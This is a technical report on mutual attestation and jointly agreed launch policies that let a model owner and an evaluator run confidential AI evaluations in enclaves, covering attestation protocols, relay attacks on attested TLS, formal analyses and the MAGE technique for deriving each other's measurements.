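# Mutual attestation and jointly agreed launch policies for two-party enclave workloads

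## Two parties that distrust each other, one computation, and what attestation proves

Mutual attestation is a procedure in which two enclaves verify each other's software before they exchange secrets. An enclave is a hardware-isolated environment, now often a whole virtual machine, whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The procedure is for organisations that want to run a joint computation on material that neither will show the other. Hospitals could pool patient records this way, and manufacturers could trace faults with their suppliers. In AI, the usual case is an evaluation, where a model owner supplies secret model weights and the code that runs them, and an evaluator supplies secret test prompts and the code that grades the answers. Both want a score they can believe.

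### The dual confidentiality problem

Evaluators ordinarily send their prompts through the owner's API, the interface customers use to reach the model, so the prompts arrive on the owner's machines in plain text. The owner can promise not to log them, and a contract can back the promise. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) accept that such promises have long kept test prompts confidential, but they worry that prompts end up in a later training run, which can happen without bad faith. Most of them work at Google or at OpenMined, the non-profit whose software they use. They cite Xu and colleagues, who tested 31 models and found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half. A model that has trained on the test can score higher without being any better. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare this to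 a student who has peeked at the exam questions.

The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the weights and run the tests on its own machines. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds a copy can run it, alter it or pass it on. They are the product of a very large investment, and the model may have dangerous uses. Owners grant direct access for some high-stakes safety tests, but mostly to people with close ties to the company, such as employees. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Beers and Toner (2025) describe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* how outside researchers who want any deep access typically face long legal agreements, a visit to a secure facility or limits on what they may ask. So one side has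 to carry the risk, as OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes.

In principle, two parties can use a cryptographic technique called secure multi-party computation to compute a joint result while each keeps its input private, but it is slow. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading system needs about five minutes to produce a single token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. The same survey puts the overhead of a GPU enclave at under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. GPU support matters a great deal. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) ran safety benchmarks in enclaves that had only ordinary processors, at 21.7 times the cost of normal GPU inference. Enclaves are faster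 than secure multi-party computation, but they don't offer a purely mathematical guarantee, so the parties must trust the chip maker and whoever guards the building.

### What an enclave does

On an ordinary server, each layer of software can inspect the layers above it. The hypervisor, the program that lets many virtual machines share one server, can read the memory of every one of them, and so can the host, meaning whoever runs the physical machine or the cloud account. An enclave prevents both from reading its memory. Schnabl and colleagues describe it as "a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer". When the enclave starts, the chip generates a fresh key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

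Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single process. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a full virtual machine with its own operating system. This eased the memory limits that had kept machine-learning workloads out of enclaves. NVIDIA's H100 and later chips extend the protection to the GPU.

The only power the host keeps is the ability to turn the enclave off. Powell (2022) writes in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* that AMD assumes a cloud provider might run a malicious hypervisor, attach rogue devices, or tamper with the software image before launch. AMD trusts the provider only for availability, because encryption cannot force anyone to keep a machine switched on. The same holds if the model owner or the evaluator is the host. In the scheme of Trask and colleagues, the party that launches and pays for the enclave gains no privilege except the ability to turn it off.

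Encrypted memory alone does not protect secrets, though, because a host could start a genuine enclave and load it with software that copies them out. A remote party therefore needs to know what software the enclave contains before sending it anything.

### Measurement and signature

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into an enclave. A hash function turns input of any length into a short fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same value. On AMD's chips a separate security processor computes the measurement while the hypervisor loads the virtual machine into memory, one page at a time. For each page it updates a running value, the launch digest (LD). Powell gives the rule in slightly simplified form:

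LD := Hash(LD || page || metadata)

Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so altering, omitting or reordering pages changes the final digest. The hypervisor still loads the pages and can load the wrong thing, but the result will then not match the expected digest.

The launch digest covers what is in memory at the start. To cover the software a virtual machine loads afterward, each layer has to measure the next. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives a three-layer example. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting that, and the kernel could then measure an application. No layer must be able to alter the record of its own measurement, because a corrupted bootloader could then replace its record with that of a clean one.

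In practice, a weakness of attestation is how far up the software stack the chain reaches. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) separates four levels: the chip, its firmware, the guest kernel, and everything above the kernel, including the applications. The most basic deployed attestations for confidential virtual machines mainly cover the chip and firmware, and describe them only at launch. This tells an evaluator little about the code that will handle its prompts, which runs at the top level. Additional components, such as a virtual version of the security module that stores boot measurements in many PCs, can extend the record to higher levels.

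The chip then signs the enclave's measurement with a key rooted in the hardware, producing an attestation report. On AMD's chips, the signing key is derived from a secret unique to the chip and the security versions of its firmware and microcode. A security version is a number that lets a verifier refuse any release older than a chosen minimum. A chip with old firmware therefore cannot produce the key that goes with newer firmware. To smooth an update, the hypervisor may have the chip report a lower version than the one it runs, but never a higher one. AMD certifies each chip's key through an intermediate authority, which AMD's root authority certifies. Anyone who holds the root certificate can follow the signatures from the report back to AMD.

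Two more items make the report usable over a network. The verifier sends a random number, called a nonce, and checks that it is bound into the report, so an old report can't be replayed. The enclave also generates a key pair and puts a digest of the public key into a 64-byte field, which the firmware copies into the report without interpreting it. Only the enclave that the report describes can decrypt data encrypted to that key. Without the digest, a host could show a genuine report from one machine and send the data to another.

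A valid report proves that a genuine chip, with firmware at a known version, launched contents with a particular hash, and that those contents hold a particular key. It does not prove that the contents are safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs a remote-login service, which would let an administrator change the code after the signed hash has gone out. The party checking the report has to assess the whole trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Published attacks on enclaves show that even trust in the chip can be misplaced. Microcode and security-processor firmware are proprietary and closed to inspection, so users have to trust the chip maker about them. For the layers above, a hash is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it, which is why reproducible builds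 become important later in this report.

### Who does the checking

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, provides a common vocabulary for attestation. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. It describes roles, and one organisation or machine can hold several of them.

| Role | Task in RFC 9334 | In a two-party evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- |
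| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The enclave that will receive weights or prompts |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably | The chip maker, through its certificates |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to compare the evidence with | Open to dispute |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a policy | Each party's own software, or an attestation service |
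| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The owner before it releases weights, the evaluator before it releases prompts |

A reference value is the measurement a verifier expects and compares with the reported one. The comparison can test for equality, but RFC 9334 also allows a range, which suits version numbers, and membership in a set, which suits a list of approved releases.

The choice of verifier affects how much one party has to trust the other. In the 2026 pilot with a Gemini model, Google owned the model, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increased the trust placed in Google.

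RFC 9334 describes a use case close to the model owner's half of the problem. A manufacturer wants to run its machine-learning model on customers' devices without letting the customers see it. A protected environment on the device attests to the manufacturer's server, which then releases the model or a decryption key. Only the device provides evidence, because its owner contributes no secret code. Imamura (2026), in *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem*, treats this one-way check as the standard model and contrasts it with mutual attestation, where every enclave is both attester and verifier.

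### From one user to two

Hardware makers built enclaves to protect a customer from a cloud operator. Protecting two customers from each other takes an extra step, which Trask and colleagues explain with an old puzzle. Two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. One of them launches an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts one number from each, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, obtain the signed report and check that the measurement in it matches the program before they upload their balances. Launching the enclave gives the first millionaire no advantage, because any change to the program would change the measurement that the other one checks.

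The hardware is the same as before, but the millionaires have to agree on which program to trust, a choice a single customer makes alone. They also have to consider what the program's output reveals. If it printed the difference between their balances, each could calculate the other's fortune even though the enclave had worked correctly.

An AI evaluation is harder than the millionaires' puzzle in two ways. First, the millionaires' only secrets were numbers, and both could read all the code, whereas a model owner's inference code and an evaluator's grading code may themselves be trade secrets. Second, a standard confidential virtual machine hides its contents from the host but, as Thijsman and colleagues point out, assumes that everything inside it is mutually trusted. If both parties load their programs into one such machine with no further barrier, the owner's code may be able to read the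 evaluator's prompts. Thijsman and colleagues sandbox each party's code within a single enclave. The alternative is to give each party a compartment, an enclave holding only that party's code and secrets, and to have the compartments attest to each other.

### What a launch policy has to settle

However the parties arrange the enclaves, they need a launch policy, an agreed document listing which measurements, versions and settings they accept, and for what purpose. Google Cloud uses the term more narrowly. Its *Launch policies* are labels that a program's author builds into a container image to limit what the operator may override, such as the start-up command or the handling of logs. A related feature in AMD's firmware stops a launch if the digest differs from one the guest's owner has signed. It is designed for a single owner, so two parties must arrange a joint decision themselves.

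A list of approved programs is not enough, because two approved programs can still leak data if one can send its data to the wrong place. The "Commitment Manifest" of Thijsman and colleagues is a good model for addressing this. It specifies the participants, the components, the channels along which data may pass between components, and the permitted outputs.

The parties choose which hardware and firmware to accept by specifying chip types, minimum security versions and settings such as whether debugging is off. AMD's attestation report gives both the firmware version now running and a "committed" version, below which the host cannot roll back. A minimum should apply to the committed version, since the running one may be provisional.

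**Who receives the output, and in what form.** Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave release one aggregate result and publish it in a public log, tied to hashes of the model and the tests. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot with stand-in assets, in which only the researcher who started the job received the results. An evaluator that wants full answers is asking to see more of the model's behaviour than one that wants a score, and the owner should know which of the two its signature allows.

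Thijsman and colleagues seal their manifest into the attested state, so nobody can alter it while the enclave runs. They contrast this with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, where participants can vote to change the specification. A sealed policy lets each side be certain what will happen to its data, but it cannot allow a security patch during a run.

### Who supplies the accepted measurements

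All of this presupposes that somebody can say which measurements are the right ones. Imamura counts five existing ways to give mutually attesting enclaves their reference values, and adds a sixth. For two parties that distrust each other, the proposals come down to three views:

- The code itself should supply them, with each enclave working out its counterpart's expected measurement from source code or a shared image that it already carries.
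- The two parties should supply them, in a launch policy that both sign before anything starts.
- An outside authority should supply them, by approving measurements on behalf of parties who cannot or will not judge the code themselves.

People who hold these views disagree about whether a neutral enclave has to run the exchange, whether a party can approve code it isn't allowed to read, how to handle patches while an agreement is in force, and how much a matching measurement proves.

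## How two enclaves check each other before data moves

Before any prompts or model outputs move, each compartment must prove to the other what software it contains, and the two must agree on an encryption key that nobody else knows, including whoever hosts them. As in a one-way check, each attestation report must cover the keys as well as the software. Imamura gives a compact example and demonstrates it with two Python programs. Below, A is the model owner's compartment and B is the evaluator's.

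### The exchange, step by step

Imamura's programs get their reports from a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), the security module found in many PCs, which keeps measurements in registers. Software can change a register only by having the TPM hash a new value together with the old one or, for some registers, reset the contents, so it cannot write a value of its choice. The TPM's attestation report, called a quote, is a signed statement of what the registers hold.

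This is how A checks B:

1. A generates a temporary key pair (priv_A and pub_A) and a random nonce, n_A. B does the same.
2. A obtains r_B, the reference value for B's code. In Imamura's scheme A computes it from B's source.
3. A and B exchange nonces and public keys.
4. Each compartment combines its own private key with the other's public key. This is a Diffie–Hellman exchange: both arrive at the same secret, Z, which someone who has seen only the public keys cannot compute. From Z each derives two keys, VK for use in the reports and SK for encrypting messages.
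5. B has its TPM create a signing key. B then resets a register, adds the hash of its own source code, and requests a quote that includes a value computed from the session.
6. B sends A the quote, the signature, the register's value and the public half of the signing key.
7. A runs the checks listed below.
8. Once both directions have succeeded, A and B exchange messages encrypted under SK.

The session value in step 5 is

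SHA256(n_A || pub_B || pub_A || VK)

where SHA256 is a hash function and the bars join the items end to end. The TPM signs this value together with the register contents, so one signature covers both B's software and this particular session. B checks A by the same steps, independently, using its own nonce and the two public keys in the opposite order.

A accepts B only if all of these hold:

- The signature on the quote is valid under the signing key that B sent.
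- The signed data has the structure of a genuine TPM quote.
- The session value in the quote equals the one that A computes for itself, from its own nonce, the two public keys and its own copy of VK.
- The register value that B sent hashes to the digest in the quote. (The TPM signs a digest of the registers, so the value has to travel separately.)
- The register value equals r_B.

Two parties that distrust each other would also need to check that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware. Imamura's prototype runs on software emulators of the TPM and accepts any signing key it receives. Each program also measures itself, so a dishonest program could put the hash of honest code into its register. Imamura acknowledges both simplifications. In production, the operating system kernel would measure each program, using a register that ordinary programs cannot reset.

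Imamura also sets out the exchange for Amazon's AWS Nitro Enclaves. The nonce goes into one field of the signed document and the session information into another, and A validates a chain of certificates that leads back to Amazon. On an AMD chip, the 32-byte hash would fit into the report's 64-byte field. Imamura's Nitro programs only compute reference values and do not run the exchange. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built mutual attestation between two hardware-protected virtual machines, using chips from the Chinese maker Hygon. Their system, TLSLatch, differs from Imamura's protocol in ways that matter below.

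### Removing one element at a time

Without the nonce, a host could change the software and replay an old report. Imamura's session value still gives some protection without a nonce, because the hash includes A's public key and A generates a new key for every session, so an old report would not match. The nonce becomes essential if A reuses its key pair. A timestamp would be a poor substitute, because an enclave usually has no clock it can trust. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, points out that without a trusted clock, a report signed before the connection could date from any time in the past.

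Nonces and temporary keys also depend on good random numbers, but an attestation report doesn't show whether the numbers were random. AMD's firmware signs the session value without checking how the software inside the virtual machine generated its key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) list ways randomness can fail, including cloning or rolling back a virtual machine so that it repeats earlier "random" values. They also cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, some of which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

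If the attestation report contains the nonce but no keys, an attacker sitting between the evaluator's compartment and the owner's can relay it. The attacker forwards the evaluator's nonce to the genuine enclave, gets back a fresh and valid report, and hands that to the evaluator along with its own public key. The evaluator then encrypts its prompts to the attacker. *TEE Anchor* describes this relay attack and calls constructions that bind only a nonce weak.

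Gu and colleagues define the attacker's success as three events happening together:

Win = Accept ∧ Send ∧ Recover

The client accepts the receiver and sends it the secret request, which the attacker can then read. The attack is hard to notice because the attacker can forward the request to the genuine service and return the genuine answer. An evaluator would get correct scores from the right model and have no reason to suspect that anyone had copied the prompts.

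With B's public key in the hash, the attacker can still forward the report but can't decrypt what A sends. Including A's public key shows A that B is in a session with A, not with someone in the middle. Including VK adds a little more assurance because anyone on the network can see the two public keys, but only a party that has completed the key exchange knows VK. A matching hash therefore shows that whatever requested the report knew the shared secret.

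Key binding fails if the private key leaks, and Gu and colleagues show that the damage depends on which key the report endorses. Several older designs use one long-lived key both to prove a server's identity and to tie its attestation to the connection. An attacker who steals that key can run the receiving end on an ordinary computer and present a genuine report for it. If the report instead endorses a key made for a single session, stealing the long-lived key is not enough for this attack. They also describe an attack that needs no stolen session key, in which the attacker runs an enclave that the client's policy accepts but whose software lets the attacker read requests. The handshake can't prevent this second attack, which only the choice of approved code can stop.

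Both compartments follow nearly the same procedure, so a report made for one role must not be accepted for the other. Gu and colleagues hash a "client" or "server" tag along with each temporary key. Imamura's session value has no tag and relies on the order of the keys. An attacker could defeat this by sending A's own nonce and public key back to A. Both orders then give the same hash, so A's own report matches the session value that A expects from B. The attacker still could not read anything, but A would believe that the evaluator's compartment was present. In Imamura's setup, the comparison with r_B detects this attack because A and B run different code. The comparison would fail to detect it if every node ran the same image, so a role tag is worth including.

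If B checks A's attestation and A asks B only for a certificate, the prompts are safe, but A will send the model's answers to any program with the right credential. Mihalcea (2026) points out in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a draft for an IETF working group, that a compromised machine can still present a valid certificate. If A checks B's attestation but B doesn't check A's, the prompts go to an unchecked program. Mihalcea calls for mutual attestation wherever several parties compute on data they don't share, so that each can tell that the others are running the correct algorithm.

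### When one side passes and the other fails

The two checks are separate, so one can succeed while the other fails. The evaluator's compartment may accept the owner's, while the owner's rejects the evaluator's because someone has rebuilt the grader since the parties agreed on its measurement. If the evaluator sent its prompts anyway, they would sit in the owner's enclave even though the run couldn't go ahead. Under Imamura's rule, no encrypted messages flow until both checks have succeeded.

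This raises a practical problem, because A's decision about B does not tell A what B has decided about A. Imamura's steps do not include a message for this. TLSLatch handles it through the order of events:

- The client sends its report first.
- The server verifies it and only then produces its own report, which incorporates the client's session value.
- The client checks the combined value. A match shows that the server runs approved software and that it accepted the client.
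- Until that check succeeds, the client holds back all further traffic, including the message that completes the connection. When that message arrives, the server can conclude that the client accepted it too.

If verification fails, TLSLatch drops the waiting traffic and keeps the destination blocked. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) likewise requires the receiver of a bad report to send a fatal alert and abort. It also defines an alert for a client whose policy demands attestation when the server declines it. Two parties that distrust each other should use such a policy, because a fallback for machines that don't support attestation would let either side avoid the check by claiming not to support it. Mihalcea lists this "graceful fallback" as one benefit of negotiation, which is sensible on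 the open internet.

*Cerisier* (2026) formalizes the same reasoning in a program logic for attestation, a set of rules for proving what a program can and can't do. In its mutual-attestation example, a client program compares the identities of two enclaves with the expected ones, reads a confirmation from each, and stops on any mismatch.

Markus Rudy, who has worked on attestation in Edgeless Systems' Contrast software, told the IETF group that a standard alert contains far too little information to diagnose a failed verification. The compartment that rejected the report has the report and can record which value differed from the expected one. The parties will want that record because an unannounced update and an attack look the same at first. Even a failed exchange discloses some information, and Mihalcea warns that evidence can contain highly specific details of a machine's hardware and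 software.

### Two compartments on one machine

The checks described so far use remote attestation, which works across a network. If both compartments run on the same machine, they may be able to use local attestation instead. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) defines this as two entities on one platform verifying each other. On Intel's SGX, the processor authenticates a local report with a secret key that only the receiving enclave on the same chip can obtain. The enclaves need no certificates or outside service, and a report from another machine fails verification.

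Sasaki and colleagues strengthen a remote check by using two enclaves on the same machine. An attacker could call a genuine SGX enclave from a tampered application, and the enclave's report would still be valid, so they add a small trusted program that measures the application. Its own enclave can derive the same secret key as the main enclave if both run on the same machine and carry the same developer's signature. The main enclave uses this key to reject evidence relayed from elsewhere. They tested the protocol with Tamarin, which searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and assumed that nobody can alter the operating system kernel after startup.

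A model owner and an evaluator could not copy this directly, because each would sign its own code and their enclaves would therefore derive different keys. Local attestation also puts both parties' secrets in one building, under one host. Two confidential virtual machines on one server can use remote attestation instead, though the check is slower.

With a single shared enclave, compartments don't need to check each other. In the framework of Trask and colleagues, the owner and the evaluator each check the same enclave before uploading anything. Both checks are one-way, so there is no confusion of roles, and neither party has to rely on the other's verdict. Keeping the two parties' code apart is still difficult, but it now has to be done inside the enclave.

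### Combining the processor's report with the GPU's

Large models run on GPUs, but a processor's report covers only the virtual machine. A GPU with confidential-computing support, such as NVIDIA's H100, produces its own report about its firmware and settings and signs it with its own key, which NVIDIA certifies. The evaluator needs to check both devices and confirm that they belong to the same system. Otherwise a host could carry out another relay attack, this time at the GPU level, by attaching an unprotected GPU to a genuine virtual machine and presenting a report from a protected GPU elsewhere.

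There are two main ways to join the reports. In one, software inside the virtual machine checks the GPU. It sends a nonce, verifies the GPU's report, opens an encrypted session with the device, and loads the model only if every step succeeds. The evaluator doesn't have to see the GPU's report. It relies on the processor's report, which must cover the software stack up to and including the code that does the checking.

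In the other arrangement, the virtual machine collects the GPU's report and forwards it with its own. The remote verifier compares each report with its own reference values and checks that both contain the same nonce. RFC 9334 calls such a system a composite device, in which a lead attester gathers evidence from the other parts. The verifier can inspect more evidence this way, but it still has to trust that the virtual machine requested the report from the GPU it will use. Both arrangements therefore rely on measured software in the virtual machine.

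The two directions of a mutual check can differ. For example, if the evaluator's grading code runs on an ordinary processor, only the check of the owner's enclave has to cover a GPU. Sardar's comparison of protocol designs excludes composite devices and assumes a single attesting environment, so its conclusions may not apply to a model running on a GPU.

### Attestation before, during or after the TLS handshake

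Most network software already encrypts its connections with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind secure websites. A TLS connection opens with a handshake in which the two ends agree on keys and the server normally proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS designs add attestation to this, and Sardar sorts them by when the enclave signs its evidence.

If an enclave gets its signed attestation report before the TLS handshake, the parties can cache the report and leave TLS unchanged. Intel's RA-TLS works roughly like this, with the report inside a certificate. The drawback is that the report may be old by the time a connection opens.

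Sheffer and colleagues propose attestation during the handshake. Each side's report contains a "binder", computed in two steps:

base = KDF(hash of the first two handshake messages)

binder = KDF(base, hash of this side's public key)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns its inputs into a value that looks random. The first two messages contain fresh random numbers and temporary public keys from both ends, so neither end can choose the result alone. The server sends its report with its certificate, and the client then does the same. This approach is appealing because applications hardly need to change and each side knows what it is connected to as soon as the handshake completes.

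TLS lets a server start sending data before the client has authenticated, which can undermine mutual attestation. If the evaluator's compartment is the server, it must therefore wait for the owner's report before sending any prompts.

With attestation after the handshake, the two ends set up an ordinary TLS connection and then exchange reports inside it. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) does this with an existing TLS feature that lets a party authenticate itself once a connection is open. Some of the same people also wrote the proposal for attestation during the handshake. Sardar adds that the first exchange must come immediately, and that nobody may send sensitive data until it succeeds. TLSLatch falls somewhere between the two approaches, running attestation alongside an unmodified handshake and holding back the client's traffic until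 the check is complete.

Supporters of attestation during the handshake argue that it saves a network round trip. Rudy's measurements suggest that this rarely matters. Connecting to a neighbouring machine took under 2 milliseconds, while setting up TLS and producing the evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds on AMD SEV-SNP and 1,020 on Intel TDX. Verifying the TDX evidence took another 340. Yaroslav Rosomakho, another participant in the IETF discussion, objected that the result may differ when the machines are on different continents. For an evaluation that runs for hours, a second at the start is negligible, so the parties can decide on security grounds whether to attest during the handshake.

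### What the formal analyses found

In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol and its attacker mathematically, and a program then searches for any sequence of messages that breaks a stated goal. According to Sardar (2026), SEAT, the IETF's working group on attested TLS, is the first IETF working group to have formal analysis in its charter. The analyses so far have mostly found problems.

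Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined designs that send attestation evidence instead of a normal certificate. The evidence proves what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker can divert a client to a different machine running the same software. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. This matters for high-value weights or prompts, because one compromised machine anywhere would be enough. Sheffer and colleagues therefore recommend using certificates and attestation together, and Mihalcea's draft makes this a goal.

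The other problem is relaying, where an attacker makes a client accept evidence from a different machine. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues modelled seven ways to tie evidence to a connection during the handshake, including nonces, the server's public key and combinations of these, and none prevented the attack. Their analysis suggests that attestation during the handshake may never be able to tie evidence firmly to the keys that encrypt application data. The researchers reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025, and a public vulnerability record followed in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. One affected specification was withdrawn in July. Privasys, another affected vendor, moved to attestation after the handshake in September.

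These results have two limits here. The models cover only a server proving itself to a client, so they do not test mutual attestation. They also allow the attacker to learn the enclave's private TLS key, whereas Sheffer and colleagues assume that this key never leaves the enclave.

The two groups disagree about the newer binder. It isn't among the seven mechanisms Sardar and colleagues list, but they say it fails too, because it contains no secret shared by the two ends. Sheffer and colleagues reply that the binder doesn't need a secret because it is unique to the connection, the enclave signs it, and an eavesdropper who copies the opening messages still lacks the private keys behind them. They consider this as strong against relays as a value taken from the completed handshake, but acknowledge that their design still needs formal validation.

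Gu and colleagues give some support to the view that a public value can be enough. TLSLatch signs a hash of the server's temporary public key, with no shared secret in it. They prove that an attacker who has stolen only the server's long-lived key can do practically no better than guess the client's secret request. But they assume that the server generated the temporary key inside the enclave and that the private half never left, and they acknowledge that their proof does not show that watching network traffic can establish this. So the dispute is largely about which keys people are willing to assume are safe.

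A model owner and an evaluator don't have to wait for the answer, because Imamura's session value meets the stricter requirement with almost no overhead. The session value includes VK, which comes from the shared secret, and the compartments compute it after the key exchange. Imamura does not claim new security for the exchange itself, which has whatever guarantees the underlying one-way protocol provides.

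No standard is close to completion. The chairs' slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026 described the initial proposal for attestation during the handshake as out of scope. As of October, the listing for the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* group showed one adopted document, Mihalcea's list of goals and use cases, and both protocol proposals were still individual drafts.

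### Changes after the check

All these protocols establish what an enclave contained when it signed, but an evaluation may keep running long after that. Mihalcea knows of no current system that can guarantee later changes will follow an agreed policy. Repeating the attestation shortens the period in which a change could go unnoticed but can't remove it. Renewing the encryption keys doesn't help in TLSLatch, because a connection keeps its original verdict until it closes.

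Sardar lists model weights among the things that evidence signed before or during the handshake can't cover, because the enclave may not have loaded them yet. An evaluator that wants to know which model it is testing needs a report made after loading. The owner's compartment could load the weights and add their hash to a measurement register before it begins the exchange with the evaluator's compartment. The evaluator would also need a reference value for the weights, which it can't compute itself because it isn't allowed to see them.

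## The case for deriving accepted measurements from the code itself

Two compartments that check each other each need the other's measurement. The safest place to keep that value seems to be the code itself, because nobody can alter measured code without changing its measurement. But two programs can't simply contain each other's hashes, even if both parties publish every line of code. The three known ways around this problem differ mainly in how much of its code each party has to show the other.

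### Why two programs can't contain each other's hashes

Let C_A be the model owner's code without any reference value, and C_B the evaluator's. If each program ends with the other's measurement, then

m_A = H(C_A || m_B)

m_B = H(C_B || m_A)

where H is the hash function that produces measurements. To finish A, the owner needs m_B, which doesn't exist until the evaluator has finished B, and the evaluator can't finish B without m_A. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *MAGE*, compare this to a deadlock, where each side waits for something the other holds.

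If the parties start with a placeholder and correct it, the corrections never end. Suppose a program's hash is the last two digits of c + 3n, where c is a number that stands for the code and n is the number written at the end of the program. Let c be 20 for A and 95 for B, and start with n = 00 in A.

| Round | Value written into A | A's measurement, then written into B | B's new measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
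| 1 | 00 | 20 | 55 |
| 2 | 55 | 85 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 05 |
| 4 | 05 | 35 | 00 |
| 5 | 00 | 20 | 55 |

In round 1, B's measurement is 55 because 95 + 3 × 20 = 155. But A still contains 00, and writing 55 into A changes A's measurement from 20 to 85, so the value in B is now wrong. By round 5 the parties are back where they started. In this example no pair of two-digit numbers satisfies both equations. With a real 256-bit hash a matching pair might exist, but nobody could feasibly find it.

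The problem arises only when the references form a loop. As Imamura notes, hard-coding works if A refers to B and B doesn't refer back. An evaluator's compartment could therefore contain the measurement of the owner's compartment, as long as the owner's compartment didn't also contain the evaluator's measurement.

Intel SGX's attestation reports also identify the key with which the developer signed the enclave. That key doesn't change when the code does, so each program can contain the other developer's key without creating a loop. Chen and Zhang object that an enclave would then accept anything that developer had ever signed, including old versions with known flaws. The problem is worse between parties that distrust each other, because the counterparty could write and sign a new program that passes the check.

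### Why keep the peer's identity in the code at all

The simplest way to break the loop is to supply the other side's measurement after the enclave's own measurement is fixed. A service could send it over the network, or the host could pass it in at launch. Imamura objects that an enclave can't judge a number it receives this way. The number might be the hash of the agreed grader or of a program that copies everything it receives, and a service that can approve reference values could approve either.

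If the reference value is derived from the code, nobody can substitute a different peer without changing the program. That change alters the program's measurement, so the counterparty's check fails. This holds even against the attacker Chen and Zhang assume, who controls all software outside the enclaves, can start any enclave, and can intercept, drop or replay messages. That attacker still can't produce a malicious enclave with a measurement chosen in advance.

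This also leaves each party with few things to check. The owner computes the measurement of its own compartment, compares it with that compartment's attestation report, and loads the weights if they match. The compartment then accepts or rejects peers by a rule the owner has already read, so a cloud administrator, a careless colleague or the evaluator cannot later substitute another accepted measurement. Minimum firmware versions can be constants in the code, since they don't depend on either program's hash.

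The problem had already arisen in OPERA, an earlier attestation service by Chen, Zhang and a colleague. OPERA's issuing enclaves gave signing keys to other enclaves on users' machines. The issuing enclave could check the recipient, but the recipient couldn't check the issuer, so an attacker could supply its own key and the user's software had to detect it. Chen and Zhang suggest that an attacker could watch for the resulting error messages to help it get onto the same machine as a particular user. Their code repository, *linux-sgx-mage*, includes a version of OPERA that uses MAGE.

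### MAGE: completing the other enclave's hash

MAGE, which Chen and Zhang presented at USENIX Security in 2022, relies on how SHA-256 processes its input. The function reads 64-byte blocks and updates a 32-byte running state after each one. Anyone who knows the state after a given block, the number of bytes processed so far, and the remaining input can finish the calculation without the earlier input.

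For two enclaves, the procedure is:

1. Each developer finishes its program except for a blank section, usually one 4 KB page, which will load last.
2. Each developer computes the hash state just before the blank section. Call these states s_A and s_B. They don't depend on what will go into the section, so there is no loop.
3. The developers exchange the states, with the byte counts and the section's position in memory, and arrange them in an agreed order as a table, T.
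4. Both write the same table into the blank section and sign their enclaves.
5. At run time, A reads s_B from its own copy of T and continues the hash over T. B does the same with s_A.

In symbols, with the byte counts and positions left out,

T = s_A || s_B

m_A = Finish(s_A, T)

m_B = Finish(s_B, T)

A holds both s_B and T, so it can compute m_B. The two-digit hash shows how this avoids the loop. Both programs now end with the numbers 20 and 95, which add up to 115. A's measurement is the last two digits of 20 + 3 × 115 = 365, so 65. B's is the last two digits of 95 + 345 = 440, so 40. Either program can compute both measurements from the two numbers it contains.

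Suppose someone edits A's table so that A accepts a different program, with code 96. A's measurement becomes the last two digits of 20 + 3 × 116 = 368, which are 68. The genuine B still accepts only 65, so it rejects the edited A.

Enclaves on the same machine can also use derived measurements for local attestation. To request a report from the processor, an SGX enclave must specify the measurement of the enclave that will receive the report. With MAGE, two enclaves from different developers can each derive the other's measurement.

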